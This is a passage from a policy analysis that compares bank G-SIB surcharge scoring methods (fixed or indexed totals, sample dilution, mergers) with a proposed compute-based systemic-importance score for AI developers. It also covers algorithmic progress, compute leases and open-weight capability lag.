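The first revision came in March 2026, with the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026). From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their combined method 1 scores fell by 3%. The banks' balance sheets had grown during the pandemic, when the government and the central bank put large sums into the economy. Banks elsewhere grew at about the same rate, so the American banks' shares barely changed.

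If every bank grows by 20%, the bank with $3 trillion of exposures will have $3.6 trillion. Its method 2 score for size will rise from 133 to 159 bp, but its method 1 score will not change.

The Federal Reserve proposed to divide the coefficients by 1.2, which matches the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two methods. That would take the example bank back to 133 bp. The Fed would then adjust the coefficients every year for growth in nominal GDP, which includes inflation, using three-year averages to smooth the changes. In 2028, for instance, it would divide the coefficients by the ratio of average GDP for 2025–2027 to average GDP for 2024–2026. A bank that grew in line with the economy would keep its score.

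The proposal also addresses the old worry about recessions by leaving the coefficients unchanged when the three-year average of GDP growth is negative, so a shrinking economy cannot raise anyone's requirement.

The Federal Reserve also asked for comments on other designs and estimated the effects of three. The first would adjust the coefficients using a consumer price index, starting from December 2015. The second would update them with the latest global totals. The third would reduce them according to how far the two scores of a "reference bank", a stand-in for a large bank just short of G-SIB status, have diverged since 2015.

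| Design | Combined method 2 scores | Average surcharge | Total surcharges in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by 1.2, then follow GDP | −22% | −0.4 points | −10% |
| Follow consumer prices since 2015 | −30% | −0.6 points | −18% |
| Use the latest global totals | −17% | −0.3 points | −2.4% |
| Follow the reference bank | −33% | −0.7 points | −22% |

Part of every reduction comes from a separate change to the funding measure, which accounts for about half of the 22% in the first row. The rest comes from the choice of index. Total surcharges would fall nine times as much under the reference-bank design as under fresh global totals.

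Indexing to consumer prices would give banks more relief at first and less later. Prices had risen by 34% since 2015, well above the one-time factor of 1.2. But they grow more slowly than GDP, by about two percentage points a year over the past decade according to the Federal Reserve. After 20 years, a bank that grew with the economy would score about a third more under the price design than under the GDP design, even with the larger initial cut.

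No final rule exists yet. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the rule would be ready shortly, but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve is also working on a five-year index for the dollar thresholds in its other rules, some of which it has not updated in four decades.

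### How much of the past to correct

Two bank trade groups, the Financial Services Forum and Bank Policy Institute (2026), want a much larger correction. They ask the Federal Reserve to divide the coefficients by 1.91, because nominal GDP rose 91% between the end of 2012 and the end of 2025, from $16.4 trillion to $31.4 trillion. They find it odd to measure past growth by the gap between two scoring methods and future growth by GDP. A correction that starts in 2019 also leaves out the economy's 34% growth over the previous seven years.

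In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, a note on the Forum's website, Campbell, Flowers and colleagues calculate that the average surcharge of the eight banks would fall from 2.7% to 2.3% under the proposal and to 1.7% with the full correction. Method 1 alone would require 1.4%.

The Federal Reserve had partly answered this in advance. The two scores moved together until 2019, so the gap between them is about 20 percentage points whether the count starts in 2014 or 2019. The industry's own note gives further support for this answer. In it, Campbell and colleagues find that a bank with a constant share of the global market would have seen its method 2 score for size rise by 29%. (The sample's exposures grew by about 66% in euros, but the dollar strengthened.) Dividing by 1.91 would leave that bank with a size score roughly a third lower than at the start, although its market share had not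 changed.

The figure of 1.91 is right if a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the American economy, but far too large if importance depends on size relative to other banks. Both views are defensible. The trade groups rely on the first when they ask for a GDP correction, and Campbell and colleagues rely on the second when they praise the Basel method for comparing a bank with the market.

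Critics of the large banks reject any one-time cut. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that requirements should rise. It notes that in 2023 the government invoked its systemic risk exception for the failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, neither of which was a G-SIB. If the failure of such banks already threatens the system, the Federal Reserve has set its reference point too high. Better Markets also quotes Bowman's June 2026 testimony that starting the correction in 2019 "was the compromise that we were able to strike." She explained that going back to 2015 would have lowered requirements further than some of her colleagues could accept.

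The CFA Institute Systemic Risk Council (2026), a group of former officials and financial experts, sees no evidence that banks hold too much capital and wants the Federal Reserve to rewrite the proposal so that total capital stays the same. It points out that American banks gained market share from European ones while holding more capital, which makes it hard to argue that the surcharges crippled them.

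These objections concern the level of capital more than the index. A regulator could accept that fixed coefficients drift, index them from now on, and still decline to lower today's requirements. Better Markets comes close to that position. It would accept yearly GDP indexing capped at 2% a year, because an uncapped index relaxes the requirement fastest during a boom, when Congress has asked for more capital. Nominal GDP has grown by about 5.1% a year since 2012, so under the cap, the score of a bank growing at that rate would rise by 3% a year, or 35% in a decade.

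The Federal Reserve's funding measure currently divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by adding risky assets without borrowing any less. The proposal would remove that denominator. *Clash of titans* (Volkova, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley supported it. The change would tend to favor banks with small risk-weighted assets over those with large ones. A score for AI developers would be open to similar manipulation if its denominator were something the developer controls.

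### Insurance supervisors also moved away from shares

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) does for insurers roughly what the Basel Committee does for banks. From 2013 it scored large insurers by their share of a sample. In 2016 it began scoring a few indicators, including derivatives trading, against reference values from outside the sample instead of the sample total. Since 2020 it has run a yearly monitoring exercise in which large insurers' combined score can rise or fall.

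The IAIS used to supply the scores for a list of the most important insurers, which required only a ranking. It now wants to know whether risk is building up in the insurance sector as a whole. Shares cannot measure this because they add up to 10,000 bp every year, whatever the total risk.

### The five labs with a frozen or indexed total

The same choice has far larger effects for AI developers. The next table shows the five labs' end-2025 scores under three designs, using Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power. The last column increases the 2024 total by 5.1%, the average yearly growth of US GDP since 2012.

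| Lab | Score, end-2024 (bp) | End-2025, share of sample (bp) | End-2025, frozen 2024 total (bp) | End-2025, total indexed to GDP (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,633 | 2,845 | 11,890 | 11,313 |
| Google DeepMind | 2,865 | 2,584 | 10,798 | 10,274 |
| Anthropic | 1,426 | 1,942 | 8,117 | 7,723 |
| Meta | 1,692 | 1,626 | 6,794 | 6,464 |
| xAI | 1,385 | 1,004 | 4,195 | 3,992 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 41,794 | 39,766 |

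A share of a sample cannot exceed 10,000 bp, but OpenAI's frozen score is 11,890 bp because OpenAI alone had 19% more computing power at the end of 2025 than all five labs combined had a year earlier. DeepMind had 8% more than that total. If OpenAI at least triples its fleet in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, its frozen score will be above 35,000 bp.

The GDP index lowers each score by only about 5%, while the five labs' total grew by 318% in 2025. At 5.1% a year, GDP would take 29 years to grow that much, and a consumer price index would take about 44. Economic indices suit banks because banks and economies grow at similar rates.

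Under a frozen total, any cut-off would soon stop separating one lab from another. Suppose the regulator designates labs that score at least 2,000 bp, the average of the five at the end of 2024. OpenAI and DeepMind qualify at that date. A year later, all five qualify under the frozen total, and even xAI has twice the required score. Under the share score, only OpenAI and DeepMind still qualify, with Anthropic just short at 1,942 bp.

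Whether that counts as a failure depends on the regulator's purpose. A list of all five labs does little to identify which would be hardest to replace, but a regulator worried about what large fleets can do may think xAI should qualify.

If the total is frozen, the cut-off is an absolute threshold. In this example, 2,000 bp always equals 293,200 H100e, so the regulator could simply publish the threshold in H100e and drop the basis points. The base year also matters more than it does for banks. The American banks and their critics disagree over seven years in which the economy grew by 34%, whereas OpenAI's computing power grew 3.7-fold in 2024 alone. If the other labs grew as fast that year, choosing the end of 2023 as the base instead of the end of 2024 would multiply every score by 3.7.

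The Federal Reserve's original reasons for freezing the total still apply, and some are stronger for AI. A lab would know its score on the day it counted its chips, without a delay like the eleven months bank regulators need to collect and check everyone's data. OpenAI's score would no longer move by hundreds of basis points depending on how Google divides its chips, because the calculation would not include DeepMind's current fleet. It would still include a poor estimate of DeepMind's 2024 fleet, but an error in that estimate would change all five scores by the same percentage and leave their order unchanged.

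With a frozen total, labs also get credit for joint restraint. If all five labs had agreed to double their computing power in 2025 instead of quadrupling it, their frozen scores would have totaled 20,000 bp rather than 41,794. Their share scores would have totaled 10,000 bp either way. The bankers' old complaint about the share score, that nobody gets credit when everybody cuts back, would matter a good deal to a government that wanted the labs to slow down together.

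### Better algorithms turn the index around

For some harms the index should fall over time, so a faster-growing index would not fix the GDP approach. The case for indexing bank scores is that economic growth makes a given balance sheet matter less. A loss of $1 trillion was 6.1% of American GDP at the end of 2012 and 3.2% at the end of 2025. The economy can absorb the same loss more easily, so the regulator lets the denominator grow and the score fall.

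Developers need fewer operations over time to reach the same level of performance, because researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and ways to select data. Economists would call this a rise in productivity, and AI researchers call it algorithmic progress. It adds to improvements in hardware, which the conversion into H100e already takes into account.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate draws on more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023, and its 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months. In the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed at a factor of about 4 a year. Both figures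 predate the models of 2026, and the current pace may well differ.

A hypothetical regulator finds that models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can give serious help to attackers and sets a threshold there. The next table compares a threshold that follows GDP with the compute a developer needs for the same capability, at the central estimate of eight months.

| Time since the threshold was set | Compute needed for the same capability (FLOP) | Threshold indexed to GDP (FLOP) |
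|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 years | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 1.10 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.16 × 10²⁶ |

After three years, the indexed threshold is 26 times too high. Most of the error comes from leaving the threshold near its old level while the methods improved, and the GDP index adds a little more.

To keep the threshold at the same capability, the regulator would have to lower it each year, which in a scoring system means shrinking the denominator. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 a year, the index I falls from 1 to 0.35, and the 2024 total of 1,466,000 H100e shrinks to about 518,000. OpenAI's score at the end of 2025 becomes roughly 33,600 bp and xAI's 11,900. To match the training that xAI's 615,000 H100e could do at the end of 2025, a developer using the previous year's methods would have needed 1.74 million,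 almost exactly the size of OpenAI's whole fleet.

### Two indices for two kinds of harm

Stronger defences complicate this, because the same capability may become less dangerous as society learns to cope with it. The index should then combine both movements:

I = R ÷ A

where A is the growth in algorithmic efficiency and R is the growth in society's ability to withstand the harm, both starting at 1. If R grows as fast as A, the two cancel and a frozen denominator is right after all. If R merely keeps pace with GDP, the index after one year is 1.051 ÷ 2.83, or 0.37, which is close to having no correction for resilience at all.

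So a frozen total would be justified only if society's defences became almost three times as strong every year. That is conceivable for computer security but hard to believe for biological attacks, where defences take years to build. Nobody has a good measure of R for either, so a regulator would have to judge it separately for each type of harm.

The reasoning used for banks still applies to outages, because a larger economy can better absorb the loss of a service of a given value. Tying the denominator to GDP makes sense for outages if the indicator is something like the value of services sold, not the number of chips. The same lab therefore needs at least two scores, one with a denominator that grows and one with a denominator that shrinks. Averaging the scores, as the Basel Committee averages its five categories, would hide the difference.

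An automatic index for algorithmic progress would also be far less reliable than one for GDP, which a government statistics office publishes and revises by small amounts. The 5-to-14-month range for algorithmic progress means a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3, which compounds to between 6 and 147 over three years. Developers also keep their best methods secret, so outsiders tend to learn of improvements late. In 2015 the Federal Reserve doubted that any simple, mechanical correction would work, a view that fits this case well, though it was probably too pessimistic about banks. A more workable rule would keep the denominator fixed for a year at a time and have the regulator test how much compute it currently takes to reproduce the abilities of a chosen older model.

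Even a precise average might not suit every lab. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reproduced important innovations from 2012–2023 in small experiments. Together with improvements from other studies, these innovations explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with compute, so a developer with a small fleet gains much less from this kind of progress than OpenAI does. Where progress is of this kind, a single index for all labs would overstate the small developer's score and understate OpenAI's.

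## What happens when developers enter, merge or trade compute

The examples so far use the same five labs. If a sixth lab with 500,000 H100e had joined the sample at the end of 2025, the total would have risen from 6,127,000 to 6,627,000 H100e. OpenAI's share score would have dropped from 2,845 to 2,630 bp, even though no existing lab's compute had changed.

### An entrant lowers every score by the same percentage

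If an entrant adds an amount n to the old total T, a firm with amount x now scores

s′ = 10,000 × x ÷ (T + n) = s × (1 − e)

where e = n ÷ (T + n) is the entrant's share of the new total. The sixth lab has 500,000 of the 6,627,000 H100e, or 7.5%, so each of the other five loses 7.5% of its score.

| Lab | Score with five labs (bp) | Score with six labs (bp) | Change (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2,845 | 2,630 | −215 |
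| Google DeepMind | 2,584 | 2,389 | −195 |
| Anthropic | 1,942 | 1,796 | −146 |
| Meta | 1,626 | 1,503 | −123 |
| xAI | 1,004 | 928 | −76 |
| Entrant | – | 754 | +754 |

When a developer enters, the largest lab loses the most basis points, but the ratios between the original five stay the same. OpenAI still scores 2.8 times as much as xAI. If xAI left the original sample instead, the other four scores would each rise by 11%.

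In practice firms enter while the others are growing, and the two effects multiply. With g and G again for the growth of the firm and of the existing sample, the new score is

s′ = s × (g ÷ G) × (1 − e)

Suppose OpenAI triples its computing power in a year, the five labs together quadruple theirs, and newcomers end the year with 10% of the total. OpenAI's score falls from 2,845 to 2,134 bp because the other four labs together grew faster, then to 1,920 bp because of the newcomers. With a cut-off of 2,000 bp, OpenAI would lose its designation only because of the newcomers. A regulator could usefully publish the two effects separately. Libertucci and colleagues do something similar for banks, splitting changes in the denominators into the effects of sample changes, exchange rates, changes of method and the banks' own business.

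A fixed cut-off also stops working as more labs join the sample. If labs with 500,000 H100e each kept joining, DeepMind would fall below 2,000 bp when the fourth joined and OpenAI when the sixth did, leaving no lab on the list. If the regulator tied the cut-off to the average score instead, a newcomer with hardly any chips would have far too much influence on it. The newcomer would raise the number of labs from five to six and lower the average from 2,000 to 1,667 bp, so Anthropic would qualify with 1,942.

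### A sample with a fixed number of places

The Basel Committee largely avoids this problem by keeping its sample close to 75 banks. A bank that grows into the top 75 pushes out the smallest member, so the total changes only by the difference between the two. If a bank with €400 billion of exposures replaces one with €390 billion, the sample total of €112.3 trillion grows by 0.01%, and a bank with a size score of 300 bp loses 0.03 bp. Libertucci and colleagues found that sample changes contributed little even to the record rise in the denominators in 2021.

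If the sample had five places for AI developers, the lab with 500,000 H100e would stay out because xAI is larger, and no score would change. A lab with 700,000 H100e would replace xAI. The other four labs would lose only 1.4% of their scores, but xAI would go from 1,004 bp to no score. The bank rules limit such drops by keeping last year's G-SIBs in the sample whatever their size.

A sample with a fixed number of places also misses growth outside it. Libertucci and colleagues totalled the Level 3 assets of all banks that report data, including those too small for the top 75. The smaller banks held 2% of the total in 2013 and 14% in 2022. An open sample would have multiplied the Level 3 score of every bank in the top 75 by 0.98 in 2013 and by 0.86 in 2022, reductions that the official scores don't include.

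### How a newcomer can change the order of the others

An entrant can change the ranking of the incumbents when the score combines several indicators, but not when it uses only one, because then the entrant multiplies all their scores by the same factor. In the next example, two invented labs have different strengths, and computing power and users each count for half of the score.

| Lab | Computing power | Users | Score before entry (bp) | Score after entry (bp) |
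|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 4,849 | 3,758 |
| B | 30 | 38 | 5,151 | 3,078 |
| Entrant | 0 | 100 | – | 3,165 |

B leads at first. When a company with many users but no computing power of its own enters, A moves ahead of B by 680 bp, although neither lab has changed.

This happens because each indicator's denominator sets the value of one unit. Before entry, the sample has 58 users, so each user is worth 86 bp (half of 10,000 ÷ 58). The entrant brings the total to 158 users, and each is then worth only 32 bp. A unit of computing power is worth 62.5 bp both before and after entry. B's advantage in users therefore loses almost two thirds of its value while A's advantage in computing power loses none, even though the official weights are still 50% each.

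A's lead over B is

5,000 × (20 ÷ total computing power − 18 ÷ total users)

The bracket turns positive once the sample has more than 72 users, so any entrant with more than 14 users and no computing power would have made it positive.

People who study decisions with several criteria call this rank reversal, and many regard it as a defect. One argument for tolerating it here is that if users can now choose among three services, having many users may make a lab less special, and the ranking ought to reflect that. But a lab would find it hard to accept a stricter requirement than its rival because a third company succeeded. Freezing the denominators prevents rank reversal, since an entrant then doesn't change them. Among 75 banks the problem is small, because one newcomer barely changes any total and can reverse only near-ties.

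### How European banks lost a quarter of their weight

The bank sample has changed slowly through both entry and uneven growth. Libertucci and colleagues tracked each region's average share of the denominators from 2013 to 2022. Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, fell from 47% to 35%. The Americas stayed at about a third. The rest of the world, mainly China, Japan, India, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, rose from 20% to 32%.

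European banks' indicators grew by 3% on average over the nine years, against 141% for banks in the rest of the world. The average denominator grew by 42%, so the formula for growth predicts that the European share would fall from 47% to 47 × 1.03 ÷ 1.42 = 34%, close to the actual 35%. Part of the gap in growth comes from changes in the sample, because the number of European banks declined while more banks from the rest of the world entered. Exchange rates explain only some of the gap. The share of world GDP held by the European countries in the exercise also fell, but only from 22.9% to 18.9%.

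Eight banks changed status. Toronto Dominion, Royal Bank of Canada, China Construction Bank and Agricultural Bank of China, all from outside Europe, became G-SIBs. The four banks that left were all European. BBVA of Spain and UniCredit of Italy lost the designation, Royal Bank of Scotland dropped out of the sample, and UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, just after the period that the data cover. Another 25 banks were G-SIBs throughout.

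The shift has continued since then. Bank of Communications became the fifth Chinese G-SIB in 2023 (第一财经). *China's ICBC Gets Global Systematically Important Bank Upgrade* (Qi, 2025) reports that in the 2025 exercise the score of Industrial and Commercial Bank of China rose by 33 basis points and that of Bank of China by 32. A Fitch Bohua analyst told Qi that the rise was partly due to exchange rates and warned that they could lower the scores a year later.

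Over nine years, this moved twelve percentage points from one continent to others and changed the status of eight banks. An AI lab with 700,000 H100e would take a tenth of an open sample on the day it joined.

### Mergers add scores together

When two firms in a sample merge, their amounts add up, so their scores do too, and no other firm's score changes. For example, two banks with scores of 80 and 70 bp are both below the 130 bp cut-off for extra capital. If they merge, the new bank scores 150 bp and must hold 1% of extra capital. This is reasonable if the failure of one large bank does more damage than the separate failures of two smaller ones. The requirement also gives banks a reason not to merge.

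A merged bank's score is not always the sum of the two banks' scores. Its accounts leave out what the two used to owe each other, which lowers its score for interconnectedness. The cap on substitutability can also lower the merged score. Two banks with 400 bp each in that category would together have 800, but the cap allows only 500, so the merged bank's final score is 60 bp below the sum.

Based on their fleets at the end of 2025, a merger of Meta's AI lab and xAI would create a lab that scores 2,629 bp. Neither reaches 2,000 bp alone, but together they would overtake DeepMind. The merged lab might also be able to do things that neither parent could. Under the training assumptions used earlier, it could reach 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 7 × 10²⁶ for Meta alone. That requires the two fleets to work together, which is far from certain.

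OpenAI's score would stay at 2,845 bp, although its customers would have three alternatives among the big labs instead of four. The sum of the squared percentage shares, which competition authorities often use, would rise from about 2,220 to 2,545. A regulator concerned about the number of independent suppliers should look at a whole-sample measure like this as well as the individual scores.

A developer could lower its score by splitting up, just as merging would raise it. OpenAI could divide its compute between two subsidiaries with about 1,420 bp each, and both would be under the cut-off. The regulator would have to add up the shares of all companies under common control, or scores would depend on corporate structure.

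### SpaceX rents out Colossus 1

Compute can also move from one developer to another without a merger. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use the entire capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre in Memphis, which SpaceX had acquired along with xAI. According to Epoch AI's directory page *Colossus 1*, the data centre holds about 276,000 H100 equivalents, and Anthropic probably began using it around 1 June.

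Under the terms in SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The bill may grow, since Anthropic's own filing put the contract's maximum value at $84.5 billion, about twice what the monthly rate adds up to, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

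Moving 276,000 H100e from xAI's end-of-2025 fleet to Anthropic's shifts 450 bp between them. xAI falls from 1,004 to 553 bp, and Anthropic rises from 1,942 to 2,393 bp, crossing the 2,000 bp line. The total and the other three scores don't change. The real shift in June was probably closer to 250 bp, because at the 2025 pace the total would have grown by about 80% by then.

This calculation follows Epoch AI in crediting chips to their user. Crediting them to their owner would leave xAI at 1,004 bp but reduce OpenAI and Anthropic to almost nothing. Crediting Colossus 1 to both its owner and its user would count its chips twice, which would raise the total to 6,403,000 H100e and lower OpenAI's share to 2,722 bp even though OpenAI's compute had not changed.

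Counting compute by user is better for a score that measures what a lab can do, but it doesn't show who can take the compute away. Colossus 1 would make up 19% of Anthropic's enlarged fleet, and SpaceX, a competitor, can reclaim it in three months. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. Three months at the full SpaceX rate cost $3.75 billion, more than a third of that.

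The bank method counts a loan between two banks in both banks' scores. The loan is an asset within the financial system for the lender and a liability within it for the borrower, and the two indicators have separate totals. A scoring system for AI could likewise count rented chips twice, under computing power for the developer using them and under a separate indicator, capacity supplied to other developers, for the one supplying them.

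The 450 bp are probably an overestimate of what xAI gave up. SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays in the links and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). And xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the passage Willison quotes.

Anthropic, by contrast, was so short of chips that it had restricted subscribers' usage at peak hours (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). On the day of its compute deal with SpaceX, it lifted those restrictions for two subscription plans and doubled the five-hour usage limits of its coding tool on most paid plans (Anthropic, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). The chips were worth more to Anthropic than to their owner, and a count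 in H100e does not measure that difference.

Leases this flexible would also make window dressing easy. A lab just above the cut-off could give notice on 2 October and drop the capacity by 31 December, or rent out its own chips for a few weeks around New Year. Banks have to shrink real positions to get the same effect. Using a yearly average of computing power would remove most of the incentive.

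### Who entered and who merged in 2025 and 2026

SpaceX is involved in most of the recent deals for which figures exist. It merged with xAI in February 2026. In April it acquired an option to buy Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, at an implied value of $60 billion, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*. It has since bought Cursor, and the Cursor and xAI teams now develop models together (Epoch AI). The next table shows how each deal would change a score based on computing power, using the total at the end of 2025.

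| Deal | Size | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX merges with xAI | No other AI lab involved | None |
| SpaceX buys Cursor | $60 billion (implied) | Adds Cursor's computing power to xAI's |
| Anthropic rents Colossus 1 | 276,000 H100e | 450 bp from xAI to Anthropic |
| Google rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX | About 280,000 H100e | Up to 457 bp from xAI to DeepMind |
| Reflection AI rents chips from SpaceX | $150 million a month | Perhaps 75 to 250 bp from xAI to the entrant |
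| Meta hires the head of Scale AI | $15 billion | None |

The Google lease began in October 2026 and costs $920 million a month. It is unclear how much of this capacity goes to DeepMind. If Google passed all of it on to cloud customers outside the sample, the sample total would shrink to 5,847,000 H100e and OpenAI's score would rise from 2,845 to 2,981 bp with no change in its own compute.

Reflection AI, a start-up that builds AI models, is the clearest case of a new entrant. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it will pay SpaceX a total of $6.3 billion through 2029. At the price Google pays, its $150 million a month buys about 46,000 H100e. At the much lower price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's 2025 cloud contracts, $1.34 per H100e-hour, it buys about 150,000. At either price, Reflection would not dilute the other four labs' scores if it joined the sample. An entrant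 dilutes scores only if it brings computing power from outside the sample, and Reflection's chips were already in the total as part of xAI's fleet.

At the same two prices, entering on the scale of the sixth lab in the opening example would cost between $6 billion and $20 billion a year for renting 500,000 H100e.

Chinese developers could enter the sample all at once if a regulator decided to include them. Their effect on the other developers' scores would depend on the indicator. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined (Epoch AI). In a sample of OpenAI and Anthropic with revenue as the only indicator, adding all six would lower each American company's score by 9% (0.10 ÷ 1.10).

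SpaceX earns more than half its revenue from leasing computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). A revenue indicator that included this rent would raise xAI's score for computing power it no longer uses.

### When an unchanged lab should score lower

A lower score is right if the entrant gives customers an alternative. When the sixth lab enters, the extra capacity that rivals would need to replace OpenAI falls from 40% to 36%. OpenAI's lower score reflects that its failure would do a little less damage, even though OpenAI did nothing to cause the change.

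The argument holds only if the entrant can keep running when the incumbent fails. The entrant with 100 users and no computing power might run its service on lab A's chips. If A then failed, its own 20 users and the entrant's 100 would all lose service. The entry has raised the number of people who depend on A from 20 to 120, but A's score has fallen from 4,849 to 3,758 bp. When an entrant builds its product on another company's model or hardware, dilution lowers that company's score even though more people depend on it. A regulator could correct for this by counting the entrant's users as A's.

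Customers must also be able to use the alternative. A small Spanish company that borrows from BBVA cannot easily switch to Agricultural Bank of China, so the growth of Chinese banks does little to reduce the harm if BBVA fails, but that growth still lowers BBVA's score. The Basel Committee can defend this because it wants to measure global importance, and national regulators keep their own lists of banks that matter domestically. A hospital whose government forbids it to use foreign AI models would have the same problem as the Spanish company, so a global score for AI developers would need similar national supplements.

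Dilution is most misleading for harm that a single developer can cause, such as the theft of a dangerous model. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance per year of having such a model stolen, independently of the others. With five labs, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. A sixth lab with equally poor security raises it to 11.4%. The original five labs' scores each fall by 7.5%, even though each lab is as dangerous as before and the overall risk is higher.

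## What happens when capabilities spread to more developers

In the theft example, a sixth lab brings a sixth dangerous model into the sample. The number of dangerous models can also rise without a new lab, when developers already in the sample catch up with the leader. Researchers use the term "diffusion" for this spread of a capability from its first developers to others.

### Followers catch up while leaders move on

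Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace diffusion to the falling cost of a given result. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could classify the photographs in a standard collection with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Better chips and algorithmic progress both lower the cost. In symbols, the performance p that a developer gets for i dollars is

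p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, a given performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developer with the largest budget keeps reaching new levels first.

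An example with invented budgets shows the two effects together. Three developers have fixed budgets of $1 billion, $100 million and $1 million per training run. At the start, training a model with capability X costs $1 billion. Pilz and colleagues report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Together with a 2.8-fold yearly gain from algorithms, that cuts the cost each year to about a quarter of what it was the year before.

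| Time | Cost of a model with capability X | Developers who can afford it | What the largest developer's best model would have cost at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 billion | 1 | $1 billion |
| 20 months | $100 million | 2 | $10 billion |
| 5 years | $1 million | 3 | $1 trillion |

A share-of-sample score based on training budgets gives the three developers 9,083, 908 and 9 basis points, and these scores stay the same as capability X spreads from one developer to all three.

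Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have raised their spending faster than the rest and increasingly keep their best methods secret, which lengthens their lead. The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. A follower can also skip the training if a developer publishes its model's weights (parameters) or someone steals them. Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights are public. Closed models run only on computers that their developers control.

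### How many months the followers are behind

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier cover much the same companies as estimates for Chinese models. In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured the lag in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026), and the UK government's AI Security Institute measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI has published several estimates, most recently in *Open-weight models*.

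| Source and period | Followers | What the tests cover | Lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | General capability | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Open-weight models | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, from mathematics to hacking | 8 months |
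| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's general estimates use its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty together with each model's capability, which allows comparisons between models that have no benchmarks in common.

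For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which it could plausibly have matched the best model in the world. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as a plausible match if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. By this test, the average lag is four months. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the average lag is six months.

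Under the 5% rule, a model passes more easily as having caught up when its score is less certain, so poor data shorten the measured lag. The lag can be checked against the average gap in points. Open models scored 8 points below the leaders, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so a lag of six or seven months is more believable than one of four.

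The choice of tests matters even more. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, which it fixed in advance and which included some that are not public, V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?* reports a similar difference across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects.

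AISI tested each model's cyberattack abilities with 70 short tasks and longer attacks on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so it seemed to be narrowing, but Epoch AI's figure from October gives little sign of further narrowing.

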